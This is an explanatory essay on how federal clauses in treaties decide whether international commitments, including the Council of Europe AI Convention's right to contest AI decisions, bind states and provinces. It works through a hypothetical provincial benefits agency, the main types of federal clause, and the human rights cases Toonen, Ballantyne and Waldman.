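# Federal clauses and whether international AI commitments reach states and provinces

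## Who a treaty binds when a country is a federation

A federation is a country whose constitution divides lawmaking power between a national government and regional ones. The regions, known generally as constituent units, are called states in Australia and the United States, provinces in Canada, cantons in Switzerland and Länder in Germany. Opeskin (1996), in *Federal States in the International Legal Order*, cites a 1987 estimate that about 40 per cent of the world's people lived in formally federal countries and another third under some kind of federal arrangement.

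The national government of a federation normally makes treaties for the whole country. But treaties often deal with subjects that the constitution leaves to the constituent units, such as policing, schooling or welfare, so a national government can promise other countries something it has no power to deliver at home. Some treaties address this with a federal clause, which sets out how the treaty's duties apply to a federation and its constituent units. Commitments on artificial intelligence raise the same problem, because state and provincial offices make many of the decisions in which governments use AI.

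Suppose a state or provincial benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims. The national government has accepted an international commitment that people must be able to contest such decisions, but the agency gives them no way to do so. A claimant who is refused cannot find out the basis for the decision or complain to anyone. Has the country broken its commitment, and if so, who can put things right?

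The agency is invented, but a real treaty contains a similar commitment. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of European countries separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention) for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 14 requires measures to give affected people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and an effective way to complain to the authorities. Article 3 covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, so an agency could not avoid these requirements by hiring a contractor. The equality committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "more difficult to challenge", and a right to contest decisions would partly address that concern.

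The real duty is more limited than the invented one. It concerns systems that could significantly affect human rights. It also serves a more general duty to provide remedies, which applies only as far as a country's other international obligations already require remedies and its legal system permits them. A government could argue that an ordinary dispute over a benefit payment falls outside the duty. The invented commitment has no such limits, so the effect of federalism alone is easier to see.

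The example raises three questions: who signs a treaty, who is responsible for it internationally, and who has the domestic power to carry it out. In a federation the answers can differ, whereas in a country with a single national legislature the answer to all three is more or less "the national authorities".

### Who signs, and what a signature does

Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. The United States signed it and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning law that grows out of the settled practice of countries. (International lawyers call a whole country a "state", which is awkward next to California and Victoria; "country" is the safer word.)

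Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country without documentary proof of authority. Most other people, including provincial premiers, need "full powers", a document in which the competent national authority names them as the country's representative. Under Article 8, a signature made without authority has no legal effect unless the country later confirms it.

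Constituent units rarely have treaty power of their own. Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a single sentence providing that every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties. An earlier draft had a second paragraph on the members of federal unions, but governments dropped it before adopting the final text. The German Länder can make treaties on subjects within their own legislative powers if the federation consents, and Swiss cantons, when Opeskin wrote, had a narrower power over matters such as police relations with their neighbours. In Australia, Canada and the United States, Opeskin notes, domestic law generally governs an agreement between a constituent unit and a foreign country, unless the agreement is purely political. If a Canadian province and a foreign ministry exchanged promises about appeals against AI decisions, Canada would ordinarily have no obligation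 under treaty law.

Where a treaty calls for ratification, signing it does not by itself make a country a party. The country must also ratify it, which is the formal act of consenting to the treaty internationally. Article 18 still obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is much lighter than performing the treaty. A state agency that kept refusing appeals would probably not breach it, since one agency's practice hardly defeats the purpose of a whole convention.

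The AI Convention is at this stage. Article 30 makes it subject to ratification, and it enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories. The United States signed on 5 September 2024 and Canada on 11 February 2025. Australia is not on the list. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On that list the Convention is four ratifications short, and neither Canada nor the United States is yet obliged to carry out Article 14.

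Many international statements about AI are not treaties. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between countries "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Legal force therefore depends on what the governments intended, so a "memorandum" can create legal duties and a "declaration" may create none. Other governments can still complain if a political declaration is broken, journalists can compare it with what the government does, and a ministry can base policy on it, but nobody can bring a claim for breach of treaty. If the promise about contesting AI decisions stood only in a summit declaration, the benefits agency's conduct would embarrass the national government but create no legal problem under international law.

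### Who answers for the agency

Once a treaty is in force for a country, Article 26 requires the country to perform it in good faith. Three strict default rules determine how far that duty reaches inside a federation.

Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory "unless a different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established". When a treaty is silent on territory, Canada's duty therefore covers every province. *The Scope of the Territorial Application of Treaties* (Doehring, 1967) discusses the draft of this article and accepts its drafters' view that the presumption already existed. It reports that of about 9,100 bilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, nearly 650, or roughly 7 per cent, had an express clause on territory. Many of those clauses concerned colonies or Berlin,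 so the count doesn't measure how often federations asked for special terms. It does show that most of these treaties were silent on territory, which makes the default important.

Doehring worried that a government might read the words "or is otherwise established" as allowing it to rely on its own private intention. He thought general principles of treaty law excluded this, because one party's intention cannot settle the matter, but he wanted tighter wording to prevent that argument. A federation therefore cannot ratify a treaty that does not mention its provinces and claim years later that it never intended to include them.

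Under Article 27 of the Convention, a country cannot justify its failure to perform a treaty by pointing to its own internal law, which includes its constitution. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the draft, had left this rule out because it thought the rule belonged to the law of state responsibility. Opeskin records that Pakistan proposed it and found general support. Article 46 makes one exception, for a country whose consent to the treaty violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties. The exception does not help a national government that had the right to ratify a treaty but then found the provinces unwilling to pass the necessary laws, because its consent was valid.

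Under international law, the provincial agency's refusal is an act of Canada. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes the conduct of any organ of a country the act of that country, whether the organ is a legislature, a court or an office that pays out benefits. It expressly includes organs "of a territorial unit". The Draft Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated this rule as customary law. Article 3 adds that domestic law does not determine whether an act is wrongful under international law, so the refusal can be a breach by Canada even if the agency fully complied with its province's statute.

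In 1934 rioters attacked southern European migrants in Kalgoorlie, a mining town in Western Australia, and Italy, Greece and Yugoslavia made claims against Australia. Opeskin supposes that the three governments blamed the police, since a stronger presence might have prevented the three days of rioting and looting or ended them sooner. The police served the state of Western Australia, but the national government had to deal with the claims. The riot was a harder case than the benefits agency's refusal, because a country does not normally answer for what private persons do, and the claimants had to rely on the authorities' failure to protect foreigners. The agency's refusal is simpler because the agency is itself part of the government.

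The usual argument for making a country answer for officials it does not control is parity between the parties. If a federation could use its constitution as an excuse, it would receive full performance from other countries while giving less. Opeskin observes that this argument is weaker for human rights treaties, which set a minimum standard for how a government treats its own people and do not exchange benefits between countries. The benefits example is of that kind, and no foreign government loses much when a province denies its residents an appeal. Still, a different argument supports the strict rule here. The refused claimant is no better off under a provincial agency than under a national one, and if the country did not answer for the province's acts, a person's protection under the treaty would depend on which office handled their file.

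### Who can carry it out

Implementation means the domestic laws and actions that carry out a treaty duty. International law mostly leaves each country to decide how to implement a treaty, and does not require it to do so before ratifying. Australia, for example, ratified an international labour convention on dismissal from work on 26 February 1993, before it had passed the act that put the convention into effect.

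Some treaties are self-executing, meaning that domestic courts can apply them without a further statute. If the duty about AI decisions were self-executing, the refused claimant could take the treaty text to a judge; otherwise, a legislature would have to act first. The country's duty towards the other parties would be the same either way. In Canada and Australia, a treaty does not generally change domestic law until a legislature passes a statute, on the reasoning that the executive makes treaties and should not be able to make law that way. In the United States, some treaties are self-executing and others are not, and the consular cases LaGrand, Avena and Medellín show that a duty can bind the country internationally without its courts enforcing it.

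Federations also differ in which legislature can pass the statute that implements a treaty. In Canada, under a 1937 court decision that Opeskin calls "much criticised", power over a treaty's subject stays where the constitution put it, so a treaty about provincial matters needs provincial laws. In Australia, High Court decisions have given the national parliament wide power to implement treaties, although state laws can still do so where that is convenient. So if two federations ratified the same commitment, the national parliament in one could order the benefits agency to hear appeals, while in the other it could only ask, bargain or offer money.

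In the United States, the national government can override the states through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars them from doing so.

### Why the wording and the constitution both matter

A treaty can change the strict defaults. Fitzmaurice (1959), writing as the Commission's rapporteur in *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties*, held that a treaty's effects depend primarily on its own terms. Where those terms leave a gap, general rules determine how far the obligation extends, when a party may lawfully not perform, where the treaty applies, and what follows from a breach. Article 29 expressly allows the parties to agree otherwise. A treaty can therefore exclude some provinces, or apply everywhere but require less of the national government on matters that belong to the provinces.

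A federal clause can narrow what Canada promises, so that a provincial agency's refusal no longer breaches the treaty. The refusal is still Canada's act under Article 4, and the clause does not make domestic law an excuse for breach. Without such a clause, Canada is in breach from the first time the agency refuses an appeal, even if its Parliament has no power to fix the problem. If the clause binds the national government only on matters within its own lawmaking power, and benefits are a provincial matter, there is no breach, and the claimant has to seek a remedy from the province.

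The same federal clause may have a quite different effect in a treaty with Australia. If the national parliament can legislate to carry out the treaty, the subject is arguably within its power, and the clause does little to reduce Australia's obligations. A country's obligations under such a clause depend partly on its constitution, so nobody can work them out from the treaty alone.

A treaty's text is not always clear by itself. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a reader begins with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The reader may then turn to the drafting history, mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an obscurity. The Council of Europe's AI Convention has a federal clause, but the convention's explanatory report comes with a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

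Other governments may need to know how a federation's constitution divides power between the national and regional levels before they can tell what the federation has promised them. Opeskin points out that this division can be in doubt, so a foreign ministry that wanted to complain about the benefits agency might first have to take a position on a question that the federation's own courts have not settled.

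## The kinds of federal clause and how each one works

Article 41 of the 1951 *Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* is a limiting clause, which binds the national government only on matters within its own lawmaking power and requires it to recommend the rest to its states or provinces. Other treaties handle federations in at least four ways. Some let the national government leave out particular provinces, some forbid any exception, some require only reasonable efforts, and some allow a federation to make a reservation.

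### The limiting clause

The wording has changed little from treaty to treaty. Article XI of the *New York Convention* (1958), which obliges countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, divides the treaty's articles by which level of government has the power to legislate on them. For articles within federal power, the national government has the same obligations as the government of a non-federal country. For articles within state or provincial power, the national government must bring them to the notice of the state or provincial authorities "with a favourable recommendation" at the earliest possible moment. If another party asks through the UN Secretary-General, the federation must also describe its law and practice, and that of its states or provinces, on a particular provision.

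If this clause applied to the commitment on contesting AI decisions, and only provinces could legislate on benefits, the national government would have to send the province a letter recommending the commitment. Forwarding the text without comment would break the treaty. If the province read the letter and did nothing, the country would still have complied. The clause applies automatically, without any government having to invoke it.

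Under this wording, a recommendation is enough only for states or provinces that the constitution does not oblige to take legislative action, so the clause does not help a federation whose constitution requires its provinces to carry out treaties. The clause also divides a treaty between the two levels of government article by article, but a single article may concern both. A duty about AI decisions, for example, would cover a national tax office and a provincial benefits agency. The words "to this extent" suggest that the national government would owe the full duty for the tax office and a recommendation for the benefits agency.

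Article 34 of UNESCO's *Convention Concerning the Protection of the World Cultural and Natural Heritage* (1972), usually called the World Heritage Convention, handles mixed subjects a little better, because it depends on which level of government has jurisdiction to implement each provision. It also drops the duty to report on request and the deadline for the recommendation, which leaves other governments fewer ways to find out what a province has done.

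Under either text, the test is whether the national parliament has the power to make the law, even if it rarely uses that power. In 1983 Australia's High Court upheld national legislation that stopped a dam in a World Heritage area in Tasmania. Byrnes (1985), in *The Implementation of Treaties in Australia After the Tasmanian Dams Case*, concluded that the national government could no longer claim in good faith that it lacked the power to carry out treaties, and so could not use Article 34 to excuse non-performance. Similarly, Khan notes in *Implementation of International and Supra-national Law by Sub-national Units* that India's constitution empowers the national parliament to make "any law for the whole or any part of the territory" to implement a treaty. In such countries a limiting clause does very little to reduce the national government's obligations. In Canada the same words could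 reduce most of a treaty about provincial matters to a duty to notify the provinces.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that drafts labour treaties, has used a looser test since 1946. Article 19(7) of its constitution distinguishes conventions that the national government "regards as appropriate under its constitutional system for federal action" from those it considers suitable for the constituent units. Each government judges this for itself. Byrnes thought Australia could go on referring labour conventions to its states under this test despite the 1983 judgment, and he noted that the Swiss government often leaves treaties to the cantons even though it could implement them itself. However, *Federal States in the International Legal Order* explains that Article 19(7) affects only the steps a government must take to bring a convention before the right authorities.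 Once a federation ratifies the convention, it has the same obligations as any other country.

### The territorial-unit clause

A territorial-unit clause lets a federation extend a treaty to some constituent units and not others. The United Nations (1980) used one in Article 93 of its convention on contracts for the international sale of goods. If a country has two or more territorial units where, under its constitution, different systems of law apply to the convention's subject, it may declare that the convention extends to all of them or only some. It must name the units and can change the list at any time.

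The government has to invoke this clause by declaration; otherwise, the convention covers every unit (CISG-online, *Art. 93 CISG*). The clause also requires that different systems of law apply in different units, so a federation with one national sales law could not use it to exempt a reluctant province.

The *Memorandum on Federal Clauses* (2001), by the staff of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), gives a Canadian example. If Canada declares that a convention extends to provinces A, B and C, Canada as a country bears the duties, but only for those three provinces. It can add others as they decide to join. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds a country's whole territory unless a different intention appears, and the federal clause shows such an intention.

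If the benefits agency's province is on the list, every refusal to hear an appeal is a full breach. Otherwise, the national government has no obligations for that province, not even to send a letter.

Australian lawyers once worried that using such a clause might weaken their own parliament. On a narrow reading, the parliament's power over "external affairs" allowed it to legislate only where a treaty obliged Australia to act, so a treaty that let Australia leave out some states might give it no power over them. Opeskin records that this worry led negotiators to add an article to the 1980 Hague convention on child abduction providing that a declaration about territorial units implies nothing about how a country distributes power internally.

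### The no-exceptions clause

Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, applies the Covenant to every part of a federal country "without any limitations or exceptions". A clause like this applies automatically and treats a federation the same as any other country.

In December 1950 the UN General Assembly asked the commission preparing the Covenant to find ways to extend it as far as possible to constituent units while meeting the constitutional problems of federations. The drafters considered one proposal that, according to Opeskin, would have required national authorities only to make a favourable recommendation to the units on matters appropriate for them, but it failed.

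Article 50 excludes all exceptions, so a government cannot argue that the Covenant implies one for its provinces. The article also makes any later attempt to limit the Covenant to national matters hard to reconcile with its terms. It does not widen the territory covered, since a treaty that is silent on territory already covers all of a country. It also cannot give a national parliament power it lacks at home, so for the benefits agency the result is the same as under a treaty with no federal clause.

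### The reasonable-measures clause

Article XXIV:12 of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a reasonable-measures clause. It requires each party to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to it" to ensure that regional and local governments within its territory observe the agreement. The clause applies automatically to every party, so even a country without provinces must take such measures with its local governments.

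This clause requires the national government to make an effort, and how much depends on two conditions. A measure must be available, which presumably means the government has the legal or practical means to take it, and reasonable, which leaves room to weigh its cost. A government that pays for part of a province's benefits system could make the money conditional on an appeal procedure. If it did nothing after learning of the refusals, it would have trouble showing that it had complied.

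GATT Article XXIV:12 does not settle whether a federation only has to try to make its provinces comply. On one reading, the country is not in breach if a province refuses, as long as the national government has done what it reasonably can. On another, the country is still responsible for the province's refusal, and the article only adds a duty to do something about it. Kierstead (1993) tried to establish what federations must do from the rulings of GATT dispute panels, which had to interpret the clause.

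### The clause that permits a reservation

A reservation is a formal statement by which a country excludes or changes the legal effect of a treaty provision for itself. Article 41 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets a federation reserve the right to take on the duties in Chapter II in a way that fits the fundamental principles dividing power between its central government and its constituent units. Chapter II lists the computer crimes that each country must punish and the investigative powers its police must have. A federation must make this reservation when it signs or ratifies the convention. The AI Convention's federal clause, Article 33, also works by reservation.

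The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the cybercrime convention uses the United States to illustrate the clause. US federal criminal law generally covers conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce and leaves purely local matters to the states. An attack on a computer over the internet is a federal offence, but an attack on a stand-alone machine, or on a network inside a single building, may be a crime only if state law makes it one. This could leave some gap in coverage, which Article 41 permits.

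Several conditions keep the gap small:

- The reservation cannot touch Chapter III, on cooperation between countries. A federation must help to find a fugitive or collect evidence even in a state whose own law does not criminalise the conduct.
- It may not "exclude or substantially diminish" the duties in Chapter II, and the federation must still provide a broad and effective capacity to enforce the law.
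- On matters for the constituent units, the national government must inform them of the provisions with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act.

The drafters agreed that the clause would lead only to minor variations. They also required any federation that accedes later and wants the reservation to submit a draft in advance, so existing parties can see what it would change. No permanent court decides what counts as a substantial reduction. If parties disagree, they have to agree on a procedure for settling the dispute, which might be the Council's crime committee, arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

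Under this kind of guard, a complaint can depend on how much of the treaty falls to the provinces, which doesn't matter under a limiting clause. If the commitment on AI decisions had a clause like Article 41, one provincial agency's refusals might be a tolerable variation. But a federation would have substantially diminished its duty if its provinces made most benefits decisions and offered no appeals.

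### The benefits agency under each clause

The table applies each clause to the provincial benefits agency that refuses to hear appeals.

| Clause | Only the province can legislate on benefits | The national parliament can legislate too | How the clause takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breach | Breach | The general rules of treaty law apply |
| Limiting clause | No breach, if the national government recommended the commitment to the province | Breach | Automatically |
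| Territorial-unit clause | Breach only if the treaty extends to that province | Breach only if the treaty extends to that province | The government must declare which units it covers, or the treaty covers all |
| No-exceptions clause | Breach | Breach | Automatically |
| Reasonable-measures clause | Breach if the national government neglected steps reasonably open to it; otherwise it depends on how one reads the clause | Very likely a breach, since the government could propose a law | Automatically |
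| Reservation clause, on the Budapest model | No breach, if the federation made the reservation and the overall gap is small | Probably a breach, unless established federal principles leave benefits to the provinces | The federation must make the reservation when it joins |

### Statements and clauses that resemble federal clauses

A government can also address its federal structure in a statement of its own, as the United States does when it attaches a federalism understanding to its ratification of some treaties. In its understanding on the Covenant, the federal government undertook to implement the treaty "to the extent that it exercises legislative and judicial jurisdiction" over the subject, and left the rest to state and local governments. Unlike a federal clause, an understanding is not part of the treaty text that every party accepted.

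When the United States attaches a federalism statement to a treaty, the statement's legal effect depends on its purpose. If it merely describes which officials will carry out the treaty, the United States is still responsible for all of the treaty's obligations. If it is meant to reduce those obligations, it is a reservation, because the Vienna Convention defines a reservation by its purpose, whatever it is called. The European Court of Human Rights took the same approach in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), when it treated a Swiss "interpretative declaration" as a reservation.

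Australia's government drew the distinction explicitly in a policy it followed from 1983, which Byrnes reproduces. It was willing to state that national, state and territory authorities would each carry out a treaty within their powers, but only if the statement clearly left Australia's obligations unchanged. In 1984 it withdrew its federal reservation to the Covenant and deposited such a statement.

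The United States also attaches non-self-execution declarations to treaties. These declarations concern the courts and leave the country's duties to other countries unchanged. They affect the states indirectly because, as Khan notes, the Supreme Court gives treaties supremacy over state law only when they are self-executing.

Colonial clauses deal with overseas territories whose foreign relations a country conducts. The Refugee Convention has one in Article 40, just before its federal clause. Like a territorial-unit clause, it lets the government name the places the treaty will cover, but the default is the opposite. The Refugee Convention doesn't apply to a colony until the government extends it there, while the sales convention applies to a province unless a declaration excludes it.

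### The unequal-duties objection

Countries with a single legislature tend to resist federal clauses. *Federal State Clause, Territorial Units Clause and Federal Reservation* describes their complaint that the clauses upset the balance of rights and obligations between federal and unitary countries. On half a treaty's subjects, a federation may have to do little more than recommend action to its states or provinces, yet it can demand full performance from the other parties.

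Some federations also consider federal clauses unfair to unitary countries. At the Washington conference that produced a 1973 convention on international wills, Australia's delegation opposed any federal clause as "discriminatory" against them, but the conference adopted a Canadian clause anyway. Byrnes adds that a federation gets credit for a substantial promise it hasn't really made. In labour treaties, the inequality could also give federations a competitive advantage, and fear of this contributed to the revision of the ILO's constitution in 1946.

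Federations that take on fewer duties through a federal clause keep the same rights only under some treaties. Under Article 93 of the sales convention, a business in an excluded province counts as located outside the treaty, so the province's traders lose the benefits along with the duties. Article XIV of the New York Convention lets a country rely on the convention against others only to the extent that it is itself bound. A federation is most likely to keep the same rights where a treaty has a limiting clause and no such safeguard. This matters less for human rights treaties, under which countries exchange few benefits.

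Whether federations have fewer duties depends on their constitutions, so a limiting clause creates inequality among federations too.

The usual reply is that federations would stay out without these clauses, and a partial commitment is better than none. For private law treaties, the HCCH memorandum argues that without an acceptable clause a federation may be unable to join unless all its territorial units support the treaty, which at best causes long delay and at worst keeps it out entirely. Canada's record gives this some support. A Canadian delegation first attended a plenary session of the Hague Conference in 1968, but the first Hague convention Canada ratified was the child abduction convention, which has a territorial-unit clause, as Leal notes in *Federal State Clauses and the Conventions of the Hague Conference*. Canada extended it only to selected provinces, according to Opeskin.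 The United States helped to negotiate the cybercrime convention, which has a reservation clause, and signed it in 2001. In a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* (2003), the Secretary of State recommended sending it to the Senate for approval. These cases don't prove that either country would have refused to join without the clauses.

Australia's history with the New York Convention is evidence against the reply. The convention had a limiting clause from the start, and by 1959 every Australian state had agreed to ratification. Ten years later the national government and the states had a firm agreement to ratify before uniform state laws were in place. By 1973 only three states had passed the necessary legislation. Australia joined seventeen years after the convention opened for signature, on the basis of a single national statute. The limiting clause would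 have let it join much sooner, but Australian governments didn't want to use it for that. Under the policy it followed from 1983, Australia normally stayed out of a treaty with a federal clause until the laws of all its states conformed.

A federal constitution also doesn't reliably predict how many treaties a country joins. Byrnes compared ratifications of the ILO's 158 conventions at the end of 1981. Among unitary countries, the United Kingdom had ratified 77 and New Zealand 54. Among federations, West Germany had ratified 64, Austria 50, Australia 43, Canada 26 and the United States 7. For the conventions of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, the totals at the end of 1983 were 47 for the United Kingdom, 35 for West Germany, 31 for the United States, 29 for Canada, 26 for Australia and 17 for New Zealand. These raw counts don't account for whether a convention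 mattered to a given country, but they still make it hard to treat federalism as the main obstacle to ratification.

Australia sometimes plainly used federalism as an excuse for not ratifying treaties. As of 1969, it had yet to ratify nine ILO conventions on subjects that belonged exclusively to the national government. By the end of 1984 it had ratified only two of them, and in 1981 a minister had attributed some of the delay to the states' failure to agree. Byrnes did not think federalism was merely a pretext, since consulting the states really did slow Australia down. But a federal clause cannot make a reluctant national government ratify a treaty.

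Article 50 of the Covenant rules out any concession to federations, yet Canada, Australia and the United States all joined. Canada acceded in 1976 and Australia ratified in 1980, both more than nine years after the Covenant opened for signature, and the United States joined later still. Australia and the United States sought some accommodation outside the treaty text, Australia through a federal reservation and the United States through an understanding. Refusing a federal clause therefore doesn't necessarily keep federations out, but it may lead them to write their own terms, which other governments have no part in drafting and may then have to decide whether to oppose.

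## The record in human rights treaties

In 1954, the UN Commission on Human Rights adopted the no-exceptions clause in Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by one vote. The clause replaced a limiting one that the United States had helped to write.

### How the limiting clause lost

The United States had wanted a federal clause early on. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the Commission and represented the country on it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Mrs. Roosevelt Warns U.S. Position on International Human Rights Covenant in Doubt* reports that she told colleagues her government could not evaluate the Covenant until it knew what the article on federal states would contain.

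The United States then wrote a draft with Australia and India. A federation could use the clause only if it declared so when it joined. On matters within the units' power, the national government would recommend the Covenant to them, ask what their law was, and pass the answers to the UN. The draft also provided that the Covenant would not bring any new subject within national jurisdiction. India argued in the General Assembly in November 1953 that expert bodies could word the article to prevent any evasion of obligations, according to the United Nations' *Third Committee, 520th Meeting* (1953).

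In a note of January 1954, which the United Nations' *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights and Measures of Implementation* reproduces, the United States asked for a federal article in the Covenant while repeating that it did not intend to sign or ratify. According to a US State Department record, a Senator Smith confirmed that he believed the Senate would never approve the Covenant, though he wanted American delegates to keep drafting. By the time the Commission finally debated the clause in 1954, the United States had withdrawn as a sponsor, leaving Australia and India to present it. Nobody can say whether the American position changed any votes, but the main argument for the clause was that it would bring federations into the Covenant, and the most powerful federation had already announced that it would not join.

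According to United Nations records of the 1954 session, supporters of a federal clause said that some federations could not join the Covenant without one, because their constituent units had authority over most of its subjects. Opponents answered that a federation could get its units' agreement before ratifying, and that human rights could not lawfully stop at a provincial border. They also objected that the clause would give federations fewer obligations than other parties.

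Belgium tried to answer the complaint about inequality with a rule that the New York Convention later adopted, under which a country can invoke a treaty against others only to the extent that it is itself bound. In the Covenant, this rule would have limited the complaints one government could bring against another, but it would not have helped residents of a province that ignored the treaty.

Denmark had earlier proposed a compromise that would let a federation make an express reservation to a particular provision that fell exclusively under its units' authority. Supporters of the limiting clause disliked reservations too, arguing that a national government with no power to commit its provinces should not commit them by ratifying and then withdraw the commitment in a reservation.

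In the 18-member Commission, Egypt moved to have no provision on federal states, and the motion failed on a tie, 8 to 8 with 2 abstentions. The Commission then voted 8 to 7, with 3 abstentions, to adopt a one-sentence Soviet text extending the Covenant to all parts of federal states. As a result, the Australian and Indian draft never came to a vote. The United Nations' *Annotations on the text of the draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955) record the losing side's complaint that the sentence ruled out both a federal clause and reservations by federations.

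By 1966 the clause was no longer controversial. The General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, adopted it for the companion covenant on economic and social rights by 72 votes to none with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations report on that session. The Committee then included the same clause in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and adopted the whole treaty unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. It deleted a parallel article on colonies, partly because many delegates thought that a treaty covers all of a country's territory whether or not it says so.

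### How the Human Rights Committee reads Article 50

The Covenant set up the Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts that reviews countries' reports. The Committee also hears complaints from individuals, but only against countries that have joined the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty with the same no-exceptions clause. Australia and Canada have joined the Protocol, but the United States has not. The Committee calls its findings "views", and no court enforces them.

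In General Comment 31, a 2004 statement of what the Covenant requires of governments, the UN Human Rights Committee restated the general rules that a country is responsible for its regional and local authorities and cannot use its constitution as an excuse. It also reminded federations of Article 50. The comment settled an argument from the drafting of the Covenant. Article 2 requires countries to adopt the necessary laws "in accordance with [their] constitutional processes", and some delegates in 1954 had thought those words dealt adequately with federations. The Committee read them as letting a country choose how to give effect to a right, but not whether to do so.

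### Tasmania's criminal law

Tasmania was the last Australian state where sex between consenting men in private was still a crime. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner there, complained to the Committee in December 1991. Tasmania had not prosecuted anyone under these laws since 1984, but its director of public prosecutions had announced in 1988 that he would prosecute if he had enough evidence.

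In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a UN Human Rights Committee case about Tasmania's law against sex between men, Australia's national government pointed out that the law was Tasmania's alone but did not offer that as an excuse. It conceded that the law arbitrarily interfered with Toonen's privacy, and forwarded the state government's denial along with its own submission. Tasmania argued that its parliament had passed the law democratically, that the law helped to stop the spread of HIV, and that morals were a domestic matter. The national government rejected the health and moral arguments, adding that criminal penalties made health campaigns harder.

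On 31 March 1994 the Committee found that Australia had violated Article 17, on privacy, together with the Covenant's non-discrimination rule, and that repealing the law would be an effective remedy. The Independent reported that Tasmania's attorney-general, Ronald Cornish, said the state had no intention of repealing it. That July the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Report of the Human Rights Commissioner* (1994) restated that Australia was internationally accountable for violations by its state governments.

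The Parliament of Australia passed the *Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act 1994* within nine months of the finding. The Act has four sections and does not mention Tasmania. It bars any national, state or territory law from arbitrarily interfering with the private sexual conduct of consenting adults. "Arbitrary" has the same meaning as in Article 17 of the Covenant. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Freedom from interference with privacy, family, home and correspondence or reputation*, the Act made the Tasmanian provisions inoperative under section 109 of Australia's constitution.

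But the provisions stayed in the state's criminal code. The national act borrowed the Covenant's wording, which let Tasmania argue that its law was not an "arbitrary" interference and so did not conflict with the act (Gelber 1996, *Tasmanian case goes to High Court*). Toonen and another campaigner, Rodney Croome, asked Australia's High Court to declare the state law invalid. Tasmania replied that they had no case to bring because it was not prosecuting either man. On 26 February 1997 the court unanimously rejected that argument and let the challenge go ahead (Cameron 1997, *Challenge to Tasmania's gay laws*).

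The court never had to decide whether the two laws conflicted. A reform bill failed in the state parliament in 1996, and another passed the upper house by one vote in 1997, according to Croome's *Gay Law Reform*. Tasmania's *Criminal Code Amendment Act 1997* received royal assent on 13 May and replaced section 122, on sex "against the order of nature", with an offence limited to sex with animals. Remedy Australia, a group that follows up such findings, notes that the Committee considers Australia's response satisfactory.

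The repeal came more than three years after the finding, and the Committee's decision was one pressure among several. Campaigners had pressed Tasmanian politicians for years, and the state risked losing a pending High Court case. But the finding led directly to the national act that made the case possible. According to an Australian Government report to the UN, the finding also led the national and state governments to adopt arrangements in July 1995 for consulting each other on complaints about state law.

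### Quebec's signs and Ontario's schools

The two leading Canadian cases also concerned laws made below the national level. John Ballantyne, Elizabeth Davidson and Gordon McIntyre were English-speaking business owners in Quebec, which allowed only French on outdoor commercial signs. McIntyre, an undertaker, had been officially notified that his "Kelly Funeral Home" sign broke the law. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down an earlier French-only rule in December 1988. Within days, Quebec's legislature passed a new one and protected it with the "notwithstanding clause" of Canada's constitution, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time.

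In *Ballantyne, Davidson and McIntyre v. Canada* (1993), as in *Toonen*, the Committee heard from both levels of government, though they were much less opposed. It found a violation of freedom of expression, because a country may choose its official languages but may not stop people from using another language outside public life. Canada was responsible for the violation even though the restriction was Quebec's. The Committee rejected a separate claim based on minority rights, because the Covenant protects minorities within a country, and English speakers are a majority in Canada even though they are a minority in Quebec.

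Quebec changed the law itself in June 1993, less than three months after the finding, to allow other languages on outdoor signs as long as French was markedly predominant. The national parliament passed no legislation on the matter. The Committee's influence is hard to judge because the five-year override was due to expire that December, and the Quebec government would have had to renew it publicly despite the recent international finding.

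Ontario did not change its law after *Waldman v. Canada* (1999). The province paid the full cost of Roman Catholic schools and nothing for schools of other religions. Arieh Waldman, who sent his children to a Jewish day school, argued that this was discrimination. Canada replied that its 1867 constitution required Ontario to fund the Catholic schools, a guarantee meant to protect what was then a vulnerable minority. The Supreme Court of Canada had already rejected a similar claim under domestic law. The Human Rights Committee held that a distinction was not reasonable and objective just because it was in the constitution, and that nothing showed Ontario's Catholics were now worse off than its Jews. Ontario did not have to fund religious schools, but if it did, it had to treat religions alike.

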